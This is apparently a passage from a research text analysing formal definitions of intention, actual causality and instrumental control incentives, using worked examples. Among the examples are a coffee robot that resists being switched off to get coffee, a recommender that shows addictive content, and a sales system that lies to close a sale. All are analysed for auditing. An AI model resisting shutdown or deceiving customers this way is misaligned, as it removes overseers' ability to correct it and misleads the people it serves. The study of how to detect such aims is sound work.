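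The full definition combines these steps. An agent follows a policy π, and the modeller chooses a reference set of policies it could have followed instead. Let O be the variables whose outcomes are in question, and let e be the setting. The agent *intentionally causes* the outcomes of O in e if the modeller can find a set of variables **Y** that includes O, a set of settings $w^Y$ for each variable Y in **Y**, and an alternative policy π̂ in the reference set, such that e belongs to the chosen settings for every variable in O and

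$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \; \leq \; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|W}}\big]$$

The left side is the agent's expected utility from the policy it follows. The right side is its expected utility from the alternative after what Ward and colleagues call a *contextual intervention*, which changes a variable in some settings only. W stands for all the chosen sets of settings together. The intervention gives each variable Y the following value:

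$$Y = \begin{cases} \text{the value } Y \text{ would have had under } \pi & \text{in the settings in } w^Y \\ \text{the value its usual equation gives} & \text{in all other settings} \end{cases}$$

Finally, both **Y** and each $w^Y$ must be minimal, so that the inequality fails if the modeller removes any variables or settings. Alice's newsletter fails the requirement on variables, and the lucky hits fail the requirement on settings.

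Ward and colleagues prove that an agent that intends to influence a variable, in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense, intentionally causes at least one of that variable's outcomes. In the recommender example, the definition now correctly covers only the nights when the viewer is awake. Fixing her behaviour on those nights raises dull content to 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, so the recommender intentionally causes her to watch then.

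The recommender example also shows that whether an intention is found depends on the reference set. In Ward and colleagues' original version, which has no sleeping viewer, the recommender can keep everyone watching either by showing addictive content or by matching each viewer's taste. Both policies are optimal, so they tie without any guarantee. The smallest set of variables is therefore empty, and comparing the addictive policy with the taste-matching one reveals no intention. The intention to keep people watching appears only when the addictive policy is compared with one that would lose viewers.

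### The garage and the coffee robot

For Bob, π is "burn", which has an expected utility of 6.2, and the only alternative is "leave". The table gives the expected utility of "leave" when various outcomes are set to the values they would have under "burn".

| Outcomes fixed as burning would have made them | Expected utility of "leave" | At least 6.2? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| Payment (I) | 7.2 | Yes |
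| Fire (G) | 7.2 | Yes |
| Car (C) | 0 | No |
| Payment and car | 7.2 | Yes, but the payment is enough alone |

Bob intends the payment and the fire, but not the loss of the car. The guaranteed payment is worth 7.2 here, rather than the 10 in the earlier table, because the intervention gives Bob only what burning would have earned him, a payout of 10 with probability 0.72.

The garage burns whenever the timber is dry, whether or not the insurer pays. In settings where the insurer refuses, fixing the fire adds nothing to Bob's utility, so the rule about settings excludes them. Under this definition, Bob therefore did not intentionally cause the fire if the insurer refuses the claim. Most people would say that he did, since he lit it for the same reason as when the insurer pays.

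In the coffee robot example, the outcome of interest is one the robot does not value. To deliver coffee, Ward and colleagues' robot has to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off. A simplified version has two requirements: the machine must run, and the robot must stay on while someone is trying to switch it off. Suppose the coffee adds 10 to the robot's utility, and running the machine and resisting the person each subtract 1. The robot does both, for a utility of 8. If it did nothing, there would be no coffee and its utility would be 0.

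| Outcomes fixed as the robot's plan would have made them | Utility of standing idle | At least 8? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine runs | 0 | No |
| The robot stays on | 0 | No |
| Both | 10 | Yes |

The two outcomes together make idleness as good as the plan, but neither does alone, because getting the coffee requires both. The pair is minimal, so the robot intentionally causes itself to stay on. Its utility contains no term for survival. Avoiding shutdown in itself only lowers that utility, and the robot does it as a means to getting the coffee. If the designer did not want the robot to resist shutdown, this resistance is a goal-directed side effect.

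A larger reference set gives the same result by a different route. Suppose the robot could also have run the machine without resisting. If staying on were guaranteed, that plan would be worth 10 − 1 = 9, which beats 8, so staying on passes without the machine. This matches Ward and colleagues' explanation that the robot could skip a step if it were going to happen anyway. On a morning when nobody tries to switch it off, the robot stays on no matter what it does, so it does not intentionally cause itself to stay on.

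The definition can leave out even an outcome that the agent values. In a case that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit to Sander Beckers, a student studies for an exam, which lowers her utility by 1. Studying brings good grades, worth 10 to her, and the grades bring a job, also worth 10, so studying is worth 19. If she got the grades without studying, the job would follow and she would have 20. If she got only the job without studying, she would have 10. Guaranteeing the grades is therefore enough to remove her reason to study, and the smallest-set rule leaves out the job. Under the definition, she intends to get the grades but not the job, although she values them equally.

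Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix the example by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her and assigning the first 10 units of utility to it. Accomplishment and the job then form a minimal pair, and she intends both. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same results in both models, since nothing in the story is random and the inequality is the same. A modeller looking for harmful aims should be careful with any variable that is both valuable in itself and a means to something further, because the further outcome may not be counted as intended.

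### Requirements for algorithmic intent

In 2022, Ashton set out seven desiderata for a definition of algorithmic intent. Ward and colleagues claim that their definition meets six of them, and they choose not to adopt the other, which concerns side effects.

| Ashton's desideratum | Ward and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|
| The agent must foresee that its action can cause the result | Met |
| The result must be foreseeable but need not be likely | Met |
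| Foreseeability and causation depend on the agent's own view | Met, if the model describes the agent's beliefs |
| Intent does not depend on success | Met, with a qualification |
| If the agent intends an end, it intends the necessary means | Met, as with the coffee robot |
| Side effects can be indirectly intended | Declined |
| An agent intends future results of future actions only if it is committed to those actions | Met, because the agent chooses a whole policy |

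The definition meets the first requirement because an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in its own model, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome, meaning a cause on that particular occasion. The second requirement prevents anyone from escaping a finding of intent by attempting something unlikely to succeed. Ashton's 2021 paper has a version of the plane-bomb case in which the owner's bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off. If the payout has a utility of 100, going shopping instead has a utility of 1, and the owner's utility ignores the passengers, then planting the bomb is worth 1.5. Shopping would be worth 2.5, more than planting the bomb, if the owner also got the payout whenever the bomb would have gone off. The owner therefore intends the payout, even though it is unlikely.

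The qualification about success comes from the way the definition refers to settings. Ward and colleagues argue that their definition meets this requirement because intent depends on the agent's model and not on what really happens. That covers the case in which Bob does not know that his insurer is bankrupt. But suppose Bob knows that the timber may be damp, strikes the match, and finds that it is. In that setting there is no fire and no payment, so he cannot have intentionally caused either. The definition can still support a law of attempts, but to call his act attempted fraud, a court would have to consider the other settings, in which he would have intentionally caused the payment.

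In a plan with several steps, an agent's commitment to later steps affects how we interpret the earlier ones. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a trolley heading for one person. An agent can throw one switch to divert it towards five people, then a second to send it onto an empty track. Whether throwing the first switch looks like saving one person or killing five depends on whether she intends to throw the second. Ward and colleagues' definition covers such plans because the agent's decision can be the choice of a whole policy.

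They decline the requirement about side effects, which has legal consequences. Ashton applied two definitions of intention (one from Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, the other from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) to the plane owner and found that, under both, the owner intends to get the insurance money but does not intend the deaths of the people on board. In England and Wales, however, a jury may find the intent needed for murder if death was virtually certain and the defendant knew it.

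Ashton therefore added a rule for oblique, or indirect, intent. An agent that directly intends one result also obliquely intends a separate outcome if the probability of that outcome, given either the action or the intended result, exceeds a chosen threshold. Conditioning on the intended result covers the unreliable bomb. Deaths are unlikely overall, but if the owner gets the payout, the plane has exploded and the people on board are dead. In Bob's case, Alice loses her car with probability 0.9 if he strikes the match and with probability 1 if the insurer pays him, so he obliquely intends that loss even at a threshold of 0.95.

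This rule needs no information about the agent's utility beyond what established the direct intent, so it would be easy to add to Ward and colleagues' definition. But it counts too many outcomes as intended. Ashton notes that the plane owner obliquely intends not to go shopping. A surgeon who must injure a patient to save her life obliquely intends the injury or, on some accounts, directly intends it. The law excuses the surgeon through separate doctrines, such as necessity, and a system that used Ashton's rule to forbid harm would need similar exceptions.

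Lawyers may want something different from a definition of intent than AI researchers do. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent is a tool for allocating blame and managing risk, and has never been simply a report of someone's mental state. Courts routinely infer or impute it for those purposes. On this view, whether to treat near-certain side effects as intended is a choice about liability. Ward and colleagues' definition explains why an agent acted, which a court might want to know, but it does not settle that choice.

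### What the agent believes

The expected utilities in these definitions come from a model of the agent's beliefs. This matters in the case of Louis, who ran over his uncle without recognising him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of an intended action settles the case before outcomes are considered. An agent intends an action only if the agent performed it, had an alternative, and expected it to be at least as good as every alternative. Louis thought the pedestrian was a stranger and would have preferred not to hit him, so he did not intend to run him over and therefore did not intend to kill his uncle by doing so.

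That argument works only because the collision was an accident. Suppose instead that Louis's brakes fail and he deliberately swerves into the pedestrian to avoid a wall. Let his own safety be worth 50 to him, his uncle's death 100 and a stranger's death 0. Given his beliefs, swerving is his best action, so he intends it. The question is whether he also intends his uncle's death.

- In Louis's own model, the pedestrian and the uncle are separate people, and swerving does not affect the uncle. Swerving is worth 50. If Louis were going to be safe anyway, driving straight on would be worth 50 too, so he intends his safety. Fixing either the pedestrian's death or the uncle's as swerving would leave it adds nothing to the value of driving on, so he intends neither.
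- In a model of the world as it is, the pedestrian's death is the uncle's death, and swerving is worth 150. Driving straight on would be worth 50 with Louis's safety guaranteed, 100 with the death guaranteed and 150 with both. The two outcomes form a minimal pair, and Louis comes out as intending to kill his uncle.

Both calculations use the same inequality, but only the first gives an acceptable answer. To apply the definition to an AI system, an auditor needs to know which events the system's model represents as distinct and which it represents as effects of the system's decision. Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version of the definition for cases where nobody can inspect that model directly.

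Because intent depends on the agent's beliefs, ignorance can also rule it out. A recommender whose model has no variable for its users' opinions cannot intend to shift them, no matter how much they change. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not let ignorance rule out blame in the same way. A driver who has had several beers may honestly think an accident unlikely, as a doctor who has not read the warnings about a drug may think it safe. To measure how blameworthy such people are, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would replace their actual beliefs with the probabilities they ought to have had.

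## Actual causality and intended outcomes

Ward and colleagues' definition concerns what an agent intentionally causes in a particular setting. An agent can hardly cause something intentionally without causing it, so the definition should fit some account of when one particular event causes another.

Philosophers call this relation actual causality, or token causality, and distinguish it from type causality. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives "smoking causes lung cancer" as an example of type causality. The claim that David got cancer last year because he had smoked heavily for 30 years concerns actual causality. Smoking can cause cancer in general without having caused David's, which might have come from asbestos.

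Identifying which events caused which others in a setting of a SCIM requires a definition of actual cause as well as the model's equations. No such definition is universally accepted yet.

### Why the but-for test fails

The obvious way to define actual causality is the but-for test used in law, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, trace it to David Hume, who wrote that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Most recent definitions build on David Lewis's 1973 version. Bob's match passes the test when the timber is dry, because the garage burns if he strikes the match but not otherwise.

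The but-for test fails when a backup would have produced the same outcome. *Three Concepts of Actual Causation* (Fischer, 2021) gives an example in which a trainee assassin shot a victim in front of a supervisor, who would have fired if the trainee had not. The trainee's bullet killed the victim, but the victim would have died without it, so the shot is not a but-for cause of the death. The supervisor did not fire, so the test does not count her as a cause either.

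This is a case of preemption, because the trainee's shot brings about the death before the backup can. As *From Type to Token* (2026) explains, Ned Hall argued in 2004 that such cases involve two concepts, dependence and production. Dependence is the counterfactual relation that the but-for test checks. Production is the process by which one event brings about another. The trainee's shot produces the death, but the death does not depend on it.

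### Halpern's definition clause by clause

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that deals with backups by asking the but-for question while holding other parts of the story fixed. They revised it in 2005. Halpern modified it again in 2015, and this is the version in his 2016 book *Actual Causality*, which Ward and colleagues use. In a given setting e, X = x is an actual cause of the outcome O = o if it meets three conditions:

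1. X = x and O = o both happen in e.
2. There is an alternative value x′ and a set of other variables **W** such that the outcome would have been different if X had been x′ while every variable in **W** kept the value it actually had.
3. X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

If **w** stands for the actual values of **W**, the second condition is

$$O_{X=x',\,\mathbf{W}=\mathbf{w}}(e) \neq o$$

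The first condition excludes events that did not happen. The third matters when X stands for several variables together. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, the combination of dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

If **W** is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. Holding variables fixed means that preempting causes count too. Let D be the trainee's decision, S whether the supervisor shoots, and T whether the target dies. The trainee shoots, the supervisor does not, and the target dies. To test whether the trainee's shot caused the death, we hold S at its actual value and suppose that the trainee does not shoot. Neither person then shoots and the target lives, so the trainee's shot is an actual cause of the death.

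The supervisor would not really have stood by in that situation. Holding her inaction fixed only isolates what the trainee's shot contributed, given what everyone else actually did.

The result also depends on which variables the model contains. In a standard example that Halpern takes from Laurie Paul and Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's throw is also accurate and would have shattered the bottle a moment later. A simple model might have variables only for the two throws and the bottle, which shatters if either child throws. If Billy's throw is held at its actual value in this model, the bottle shatters even without Suzy's throw, and the same is true with the children's roles reversed. Neither throw is therefore a cause by itself. The two throws together are a cause, and Halpern calls each one part of a cause.

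That verdict is reasonable when two sufficient causes work together, as when lightning and an arsonist's match start the same forest fire. It is wrong for Suzy, whose rock did the damage. The solution is to add variables for whether each rock hits the bottle, with an equation under which Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's does not. Billy's rock did not hit, and if that fact is held fixed, the bottle stays intact when Suzy does not throw, so her throw now counts as a cause. Billy's throw does not count, because whichever variables are held fixed, the bottle would still break without it. A model must therefore include some variable whose actual value shows how the outcome came about.

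### Earlier versions and rival definitions

The 2001 definition let the modeller set other variables to values they did not actually have. To avoid counting almost everything as a cause, it also required the cause to be sufficient for the outcome under certain changes to the other variables. In a counterexample from Hopkins and Pearl, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, but B does not fire, and C shoots the prisoner. The 2001 definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because the loading would have made a difference if B had fired and C had not.

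The 2005 revision strengthened the sufficiency requirement to exclude this case, but other counterexamples followed. In one, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, although the assassin has already decided not to poison it. The 2005 definition counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival because it would have mattered if there had been poison. The 2015 version holds variables fixed only at their actual values, so it counts neither A's loading nor the antidote as a cause. It also needs no separate sufficiency requirement.

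A small change to the bodyguard story creates a problem for all three versions. Suppose the assassin poisons the coffee because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. This case has the same structure as the trainee case.

| | Trainee and supervisor | Bodyguard and assassin |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The trainee shoots | The bodyguard adds the antidote |
| Response | The supervisor holds fire if and only if the trainee shoots | The assassin adds poison if and only if the bodyguard adds the antidote |
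| Outcome | The target dies if the trainee shoots or the supervisor does not hold fire | The victim survives if there is antidote or there is no poison |
| Intuitive verdict | The shot caused the death | The antidote did not cause the survival |

The equations are identical, so any definition that uses only the equations must classify both acts the same way. Under Halpern's definition, both are causes. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded from other examples that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations", and he added information about what is normal. In the version he later developed with Christopher Hitchcock, an imagined situation can establish a cause only if it is at least as normal as what happened. To show that the antidote caused the survival, we must imagine the assassin adding poison without an antidote,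 which contradicts his reason for adding the poison. Halpern regards that as abnormal, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause. To keep the trainee as a cause, we must then judge that a supervisor failing to fire is less abnormal than the assassin adding poison without an antidote, and the equations do not support this judgement.

Sander Beckers has developed several alternative definitions. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), which uses Halpern's 2015 definition, describes one of them as treating a cause as a necessary element of a set of facts that is sufficient for the outcome. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), Beckers objects to starting from test cases that a definition has to get right. He starts instead from the purpose of statements about actual causes, which he takes to be communicating and learning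 causal models efficiently. On his account, an event is an actual cause if the outcome depends on it in some suitably simplified version of the model.

Intuitions about the test cases are not stable either, even for the same philosophers. Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have proposed seven definitions in seven papers. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) describes how they changed their minds about what separates early preemption, as in the trainee's case, from a simple switch. In Halpern's example of a switch, an engineer diverts a train onto the right-hand track, and the two tracks rejoin before the station. Diverting the train does not cause its arrival if the model has one variable for the track the train takes, but it does if the model has a separate variable for each track, because we can then hold fixed that the train was not on the left-hand track.

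The usual definitions of actual causality assume that the actual situation and the imagined one share the same outside factors, and that the same equations govern both what we observe and what would happen under an intervention. Park, Yang and Icard (2026) argue in *Counterfactual spaces* that without such assumptions, nobody can work out the cause of an event from observing it. They take the long failure to agree on a definition as a sign that even the assumptions of structural causal models are not enough.

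Fischer responds to the disagreement by giving up the search for a single definition. *Three Concepts of Actual Causation* distinguishes total, path-changing and contributing causation, and argues that people who use causal concepts to guide their actions are better off with all three than with just one. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) keeps one general form of definition but lets the user choose which facts may be held fixed. Halpern's definition remains the usual starting point. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) uses it as a baseline for search algorithms, but lets users replace its central test because there is no consensus on the right one.

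Any proof that intended outcomes are caused outcomes depends on the chosen definition of actual cause and the chosen set of variables.

### Ward and colleagues' theorem and its corollary

Ward and colleagues state in Theorem 7 that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. From this they derive Corollary 8, that if an outcome in some setting would be the same under every policy, the agent does not intentionally cause it in that setting, whatever its policy. They use the corollary to explain why the recommender does not intentionally keep a sleeping viewer watching.

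The theorem concerns the agent's own model, so it implies that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome it believes it cannot affect. It does not show that the agent's decision really had the intended effect.

According to the published proof, the outcome would have been different under the alternative policy given by the definition of intention. The reasoning is that otherwise, guaranteeing the outcome in this setting would have been unnecessary, and the smallest-set rule would have removed the setting. The proof holds no other variables fixed, so it is an attempt to show that the decision is a but-for cause, which is more than the theorem states.

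### When the partner shoots if the agent does not

The next case is a counterexample to the corollary. This case and the later hidden-backup case are not from Ward and colleagues' paper, and the calculations for both are new.

An agent wants a target dead but does not want her partner to become a killer. The partner shoots if and only if she does not, and the target dies if either of them shoots. Her utility is 1 if the target dies and the partner has not shot, and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the model is random, so there is only one setting. If she shoots, the partner doesn't, the target dies, and her utility is 1. If she doesn't shoot, the partner does, the target still dies, and her utility is 0, so her best policy is to shoot.

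To find out what a shooter intends, we suppose that various outcomes are guaranteed to turn out as they would if she shot, and then compare shooting with not shooting.

| Guaranteed | Partner | Target | Utility of not shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Shoots | Dies | 0 |
| The death | Shoots | Dies | 0 |
| The partner's abstention | Holds fire | Survives | 0 |
| Both | Holds fire | Dies | 1 |

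Guaranteeing the death alone changes nothing, since the target would die anyway. Guaranteeing the partner's abstention alone keeps him innocent, but then nobody shoots and the target survives. Not shooting matches the utility of 1 that she gets from shooting only if both outcomes are guaranteed. The pair is minimal, so she intentionally causes both the death and the partner's abstention.

But she has only two policies, and the target dies under both. Corollary 8 then implies that she cannot intentionally cause the death, so the corollary is false as stated.

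The definition's verdict seems right, although one could reject it to defend the corollary. If the partner were certain not to shoot, the agent would still shoot, because otherwise the target would live. Suppose instead that the agent wants only to keep her partner from killing and does not care about the target, so her utility is 1 whenever the partner does not shoot. She also shoots, but guaranteeing only that the partner does not shoot would raise the utility of not shooting to 1, so for her the death is a by-product. Both agents act the same way with the same results, and the definition distinguishes them by their reasons, as it is meant to.

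Theorem 7 still holds in this case because Halpern's definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the partner did not shoot. With that fact fixed, the target would have lived if the agent had not shot either. The agent's shot is therefore an actual cause of the death, though not a but-for cause. The published proof fails here because it compares the outcomes under the two policies without holding the partner's abstention fixed, and the outcome is the same under both.

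The proof can be repaired so that it covers every case:

1. Suppose the agent intentionally causes an outcome in setting e. By the smallest-set rule, if we stop guaranteeing the outcome in e and leave all the other guarantees in place, the alternative policy becomes worse than the agent's own.
2. Only e is affected by this change. In e, therefore, the outcome must come out differently under the alternative policy once it is no longer guaranteed. If it came out the same, utility would not change.
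3. The remaining guarantees in e hold other variables at the values they have under the agent's own policy. These are their actual values, which Halpern's second condition permits us to hold fixed.

The decision is a single variable and an actual event, so it also meets Halpern's other two conditions and is therefore an actual cause of the outcome. The variables to hold fixed are the other outcomes that the agent needed along with this one.

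A weaker corollary follows from the repaired proof. An agent does not intentionally cause an outcome in a setting if no alternative decision would change that outcome, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. This covers the sleeping viewer, because once she is asleep with the app on, the app keeps playing regardless of what the recommender chooses, even with other facts held fixed. Ward and colleagues' objection to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition therefore still applies.

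The theorem depends on using Halpern's 2015 definition without the addition about normality. The agent and her partner have the same equations as the trainee and the supervisor, and as the bodyguard and the assassin. To show that her shot caused the death, we had to imagine that her partner breaks his rule and holds fire. If a definition of actual cause excluded that situation as too abnormal, she would still count as intentionally causing the death, but her shot would not be an actual cause of it.

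### When a backup is present half the time

In the second case, an agent gains 1 unit of utility if a target dies, loses 0.1 if she shoots, and cares about nothing else. With probability 1/2, there is a backup who will shoot if she does not. She knows this probability but cannot tell whether the backup is there.

If she shoots, the target is certain to die and her utility is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If she does not, the target dies only when the backup is present, so her expected utility is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. She therefore shoots. There are two settings, one with the backup present and one with it absent, and we can guarantee the death in either or both.

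| Death guaranteed | Expected utility of not shooting | At least 0.9? |
|---|---|---|
| In neither setting | 0.5 | No |
| Only where the backup is present | 0.5 | No |
| Only where there is no backup | 1 | Yes |
| In both settings | 1 | Yes, but the setting without a backup is enough alone |

With a backup present, the target would die even if the shooter did not fire, so guaranteeing his death in that setting adds nothing. The smallest-set rule therefore keeps only the setting without a backup. Under the definition, she intentionally causes the death only in that setting, although in both she aims at the same target with the same purpose and kills him.

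She does cause the death in both settings. When the backup is present, he does not fire, because she does. If we hold his not firing fixed and suppose that she doesn't fire, the target lives, so her shot is an actual cause. (As with Suzy and Billy, this requires the model to have a variable for whether the backup fires. With a variable only for his presence, her shot would be at most part of a cause.) Her decision causes the death, and she wants it, yet she does not "intentionally cause" it.

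This verdict makes sense if the aim is to find what made shooting worthwhile. Shooting raises her utility from 0 to 0.9 when there is no backup, but lowers it from 1 to 0.9 when there is one, because the death would have happened anyway and shooting takes 0.1 off her utility. She shoots only because there might be no backup, and would not shoot if she knew there was one. The rule that excludes the setting with a backup also excludes the spy's lucky hits.

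However, the spy's signal did nothing to bring about the lucky hits, whereas this agent's bullet killed the target. She also cannot tell the two settings apart, so it is odd for her intention to depend on whether there is a backup she cannot see. We would not normally accept a hidden second gunman as evidence that the first did not kill intentionally. The oddity grows as the backup becomes more likely. If he is present four times in five, not shooting is worth 0.8 and shooting is worth 0.9, so she still shoots. She then kills the target every time but counts as intentionally causing his death only one time in five.

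I think the objection succeeds if "intentionally caused" has its ordinary meaning, and that the verdict is defensible only as a technical statement about which settings gave the agent her reason for acting. I think the same about its verdict on Bob's fire when the insurer refuses to pay.

One could try to repair Ward and colleagues' definition by saying that an agent intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if its decision is an actual cause of the outcome in that setting and it intentionally causes the same outcome, by their definition, in at least one setting. This counts both of the agent's killings and Bob's fire, and still excludes the lucky hits and the sleeping viewer. But it fails when an outcome is useful in one setting and harmful to the agent's purpose in another. Suppose interference sometimes reverses the spy's signal. The minefield is to the west, he signals west, and the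 submarine goes east to safety. His signal caused it to go east, and he intends it to go east when the minefield is to the east, so the proposal would count the submarine's escape as intentional. A working repair would also have to require that the agent wants the outcome in the setting where it happened.

### Causing, intending and expected effects

Actual causation alone cannot replace a definition of intention because it does not depend on what the agent wants. When the timber is dry and the insurer is honest, Bob's match is a but-for cause of both the insurer's payment and the loss of Alice's car. A definition of actual cause treats the two effects alike, and only Bob's utility distinguishes them. Theorem 7 states that, in the agent's own model, the agent actually causes whatever it intentionally causes. The converse does not hold, because most of what an agent causes is not among its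 reasons for acting.

Instrumental control incentives (ICIs) avoid the dispute about actual causes. The nested counterfactual that defines an ICI can be evaluated using only the model's equations and the probabilities of the settings, without deciding which events to hold fixed to determine what caused a particular outcome.

To test for an ICI on the target's death in the example with the unseen backup, we keep the agent's decision to shoot but let the target's fate be what it would have been had she not shot. The target then dies only when the backup is present, and the agent's expected utility falls from 0.9 to 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so there is an ICI on the death. The calculation uses the settings with and without the backup, but it does not require us to decide who killed the target in either.

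Halpern's definition changes the decision and holds other variables at their actual values within one setting, whereas the ICI keeps the decision, changes the variable that the decision affects, and averages over settings. That average is enough for a designer who wants to know before deployment whether a system stands to gain or lose by influencing people. To determine whether the system caused a particular person's injury, an investigator needs a definition of actual cause, and such definitions are disputed.

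## Where the two definitions disagree

Ward and colleagues proved that intention has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive (ICI). By their Theorem 10, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome of a variable X only if the diagram contains a directed path from the decision D through X to a utility variable U. If no path leads from D to X, then X has the same value under the alternative policy as under the agent's own, so guaranteeing that value changes nothing and the smallest-set rule removes X. If no path leads from X to utility, the guarantee may change X but not utility, so the rule again removes X. As with the ICI, the argument holds for any policy.

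Theorem 11 is the converse. Whenever the diagram has such a path, there is a model with that diagram in which the agent has the intention. The copying model used for the ICI, in which U = D and the agent chooses D = 1, is an example. Choosing D = 0 would normally earn 0, but if X were guaranteed to be 1, that value would be copied along the path to U, and D = 0 would earn 1 too. The agent therefore intentionally causes X = 1.

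The theorems establish that a diagram allows both intention and instrumental goals or neither, but a particular model with that diagram can still have one without the other. They therefore don't fully support the view of Ward and colleagues, who call the shared criterion a key result and take it to show that intention as they define it corresponds to instrumental goals. Relations that have nothing to do with goals share the same criterion, such as the fact that, in at least one setting, a different decision would change utility through X.

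Under Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, an agent can intend a variable that has no ICI, and can also fail to intend one that has an ICI. An earlier comparison by Everitt and colleagues suggests that only the second can happen, but it used an older definition of intention, by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues. Everitt and colleagues called that definition "more refined" than the ICI because it includes only the variables that determine what an optimal policy does.

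To see why, let a be the decision the agent makes and b an alternative, and suppose that the agent observes nothing. For a single variable X, guaranteed in every setting, the two tests are:

$$\text{ICI:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{a}[U_{X_b}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{a}[U] \qquad\qquad \text{Intention:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{b}[U_{X_a}] \geq \mathbb{E}_{a}[U]$$

The ICI test keeps the agent's decision a and gives X the value it would have had under b. The intention test switches the decision to b and gives X the value it has under a. It also requires that b would be worse than a if X were not guaranteed that value. An ICI must hold under every optimal policy, while intention concerns the policy the agent follows, which need not be optimal.

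The next three cases and their numbers are new calculations, not taken from the papers. Nothing in them is random.

### A by-product that Bob dislikes

In the original garage story, Bob was indifferent to Alice's car. Suppose now that he likes Alice and the loss of her car lowers his utility by 2. The insurance payout raises it by 10, the insurer is sure to pay, and striking the match does not directly affect his utility. The diagram gains an arrow from the car to Bob's utility, so the car now lies on a path from his decision to his utility. Burning the garage gives him a utility of 10 − 2 = 8, and leaving it gives him 0.

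Burning the garage earns Bob 8, but it would earn him 10 if the car stayed as it would have been had he left the garage alone. The car therefore has an ICI. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would earn him −2. That gives him no reason to refrain from arson, so he does not intend the car's destruction.

The ICI counts this by-product because any change in utility, up or down, meets its criterion. A designer may want to know about such variables, because an agent might control them once it had the means. Suppose Bob could first push the car down the street, which would reduce his utility by 1. That plan gives him a utility of 9, so he would adopt it. He would then intend the car's safety, relative to burning the garage straight away, because burning it without moving the car would give him 10 if the car were safe anyway. But an auditor who took the ICI on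 the car as a sign that Bob wanted it destroyed would be wrong, since Bob prefers the car to be safe.

Ward and colleagues' restatement of the ICI can miss an effect of this kind because it averages utilities over everything the agent might observe, whereas Everitt and colleagues compare utilities given what the agent has observed. Suppose the car is equally likely to belong to a friend or an enemy, and Bob can see which. He burns the garage in both cases. Sparing the car would raise his utility by 2 if it is the friend's and lower it by 2 if it is the enemy's. These changes cancel in the average, so there is no ICI under the restatement, but there is one under the original definition.

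### Two equally good routes

A sales system can lie to a customer, persuade her honestly, or say nothing. Lying gives her a false belief about the product (X₁), and honest persuasion gives her a true appreciation of it (X₂). Either is enough for a sale. The system gets a utility of 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise, and it chooses to lie.

If the system lies, it loses the sale without the false belief. But honest persuasion is also an optimal policy, and under that policy the customer buys with or without the false belief. The ICI has to hold under both policies, so there is no ICI on the false belief. By the same argument there is none on the true appreciation, even though no sale can happen without one or the other. A modeller could capture the aim that the two policies share by adding a variable for whether the customer is persuaded. That variable would have an ICI, because under either policy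 the system would lose the sale if the variable took the value it has when the system stays silent.

Whether the system intends the false belief depends on the alternative.

| Lying compared with | Utility of the alternative | The same, with the false belief guaranteed | Does the system intend the false belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying nothing | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Honest persuasion | 1 | 1 | No, because the alternative needs no guarantee |

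Both answers are reasonable, but to different questions. The system had a reason to lie rather than keep quiet, because it wanted the customer to believe something that would make her buy, but it had no reason to lie rather than tell the truth. An auditor who compared lying only with telling the truth would conclude that the system did not intend to deceive anyone.

If the reference set contains both silence and honest persuasion, the result depends on how the definition is read. The definition requires that no smaller set of guarantees satisfies the inequality, but it does not specify whether the smaller set must be tested against the same alternative policy. If any policy in the reference set can be used, honest persuasion satisfies the inequality with no guarantees, so the system intends nothing. If the alternative must stay the same, the comparison with silence still counts, and the system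 intends the false belief.

The second reading fits the paper better. Ward and colleagues keep one alternative fixed throughout their proofs. They also conclude that their recommender intentionally keeps people watching by showing addictive content, although matching each viewer's taste would do equally well. On this reading, enlarging the reference set can reveal further intentions but never removes one.

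The two definitions can disagree even without an exact tie, which is rare. Suppose that honest persuasion earns slightly more than lying, say 1.01, and that an imperfectly trained system lies anyway. The only optimal policy is the honest one, so the false belief has no ICI, but the system still intends the false belief when the alternative is silence. If training stops short of the optimum, an analysis of optimal policies can describe a policy that the system doesn't follow.

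### A permit the driver does not need

A driver chooses once between road A and road B. He gets 5 for taking road A and happens to receive a permit on the way. He gets 6 for taking road B if he has the permit and nothing if he doesn't.

| | With the permit | Without the permit |
|---|---|---|
| Road A | 5 | 5 |
| Road B | 6 | 0 |

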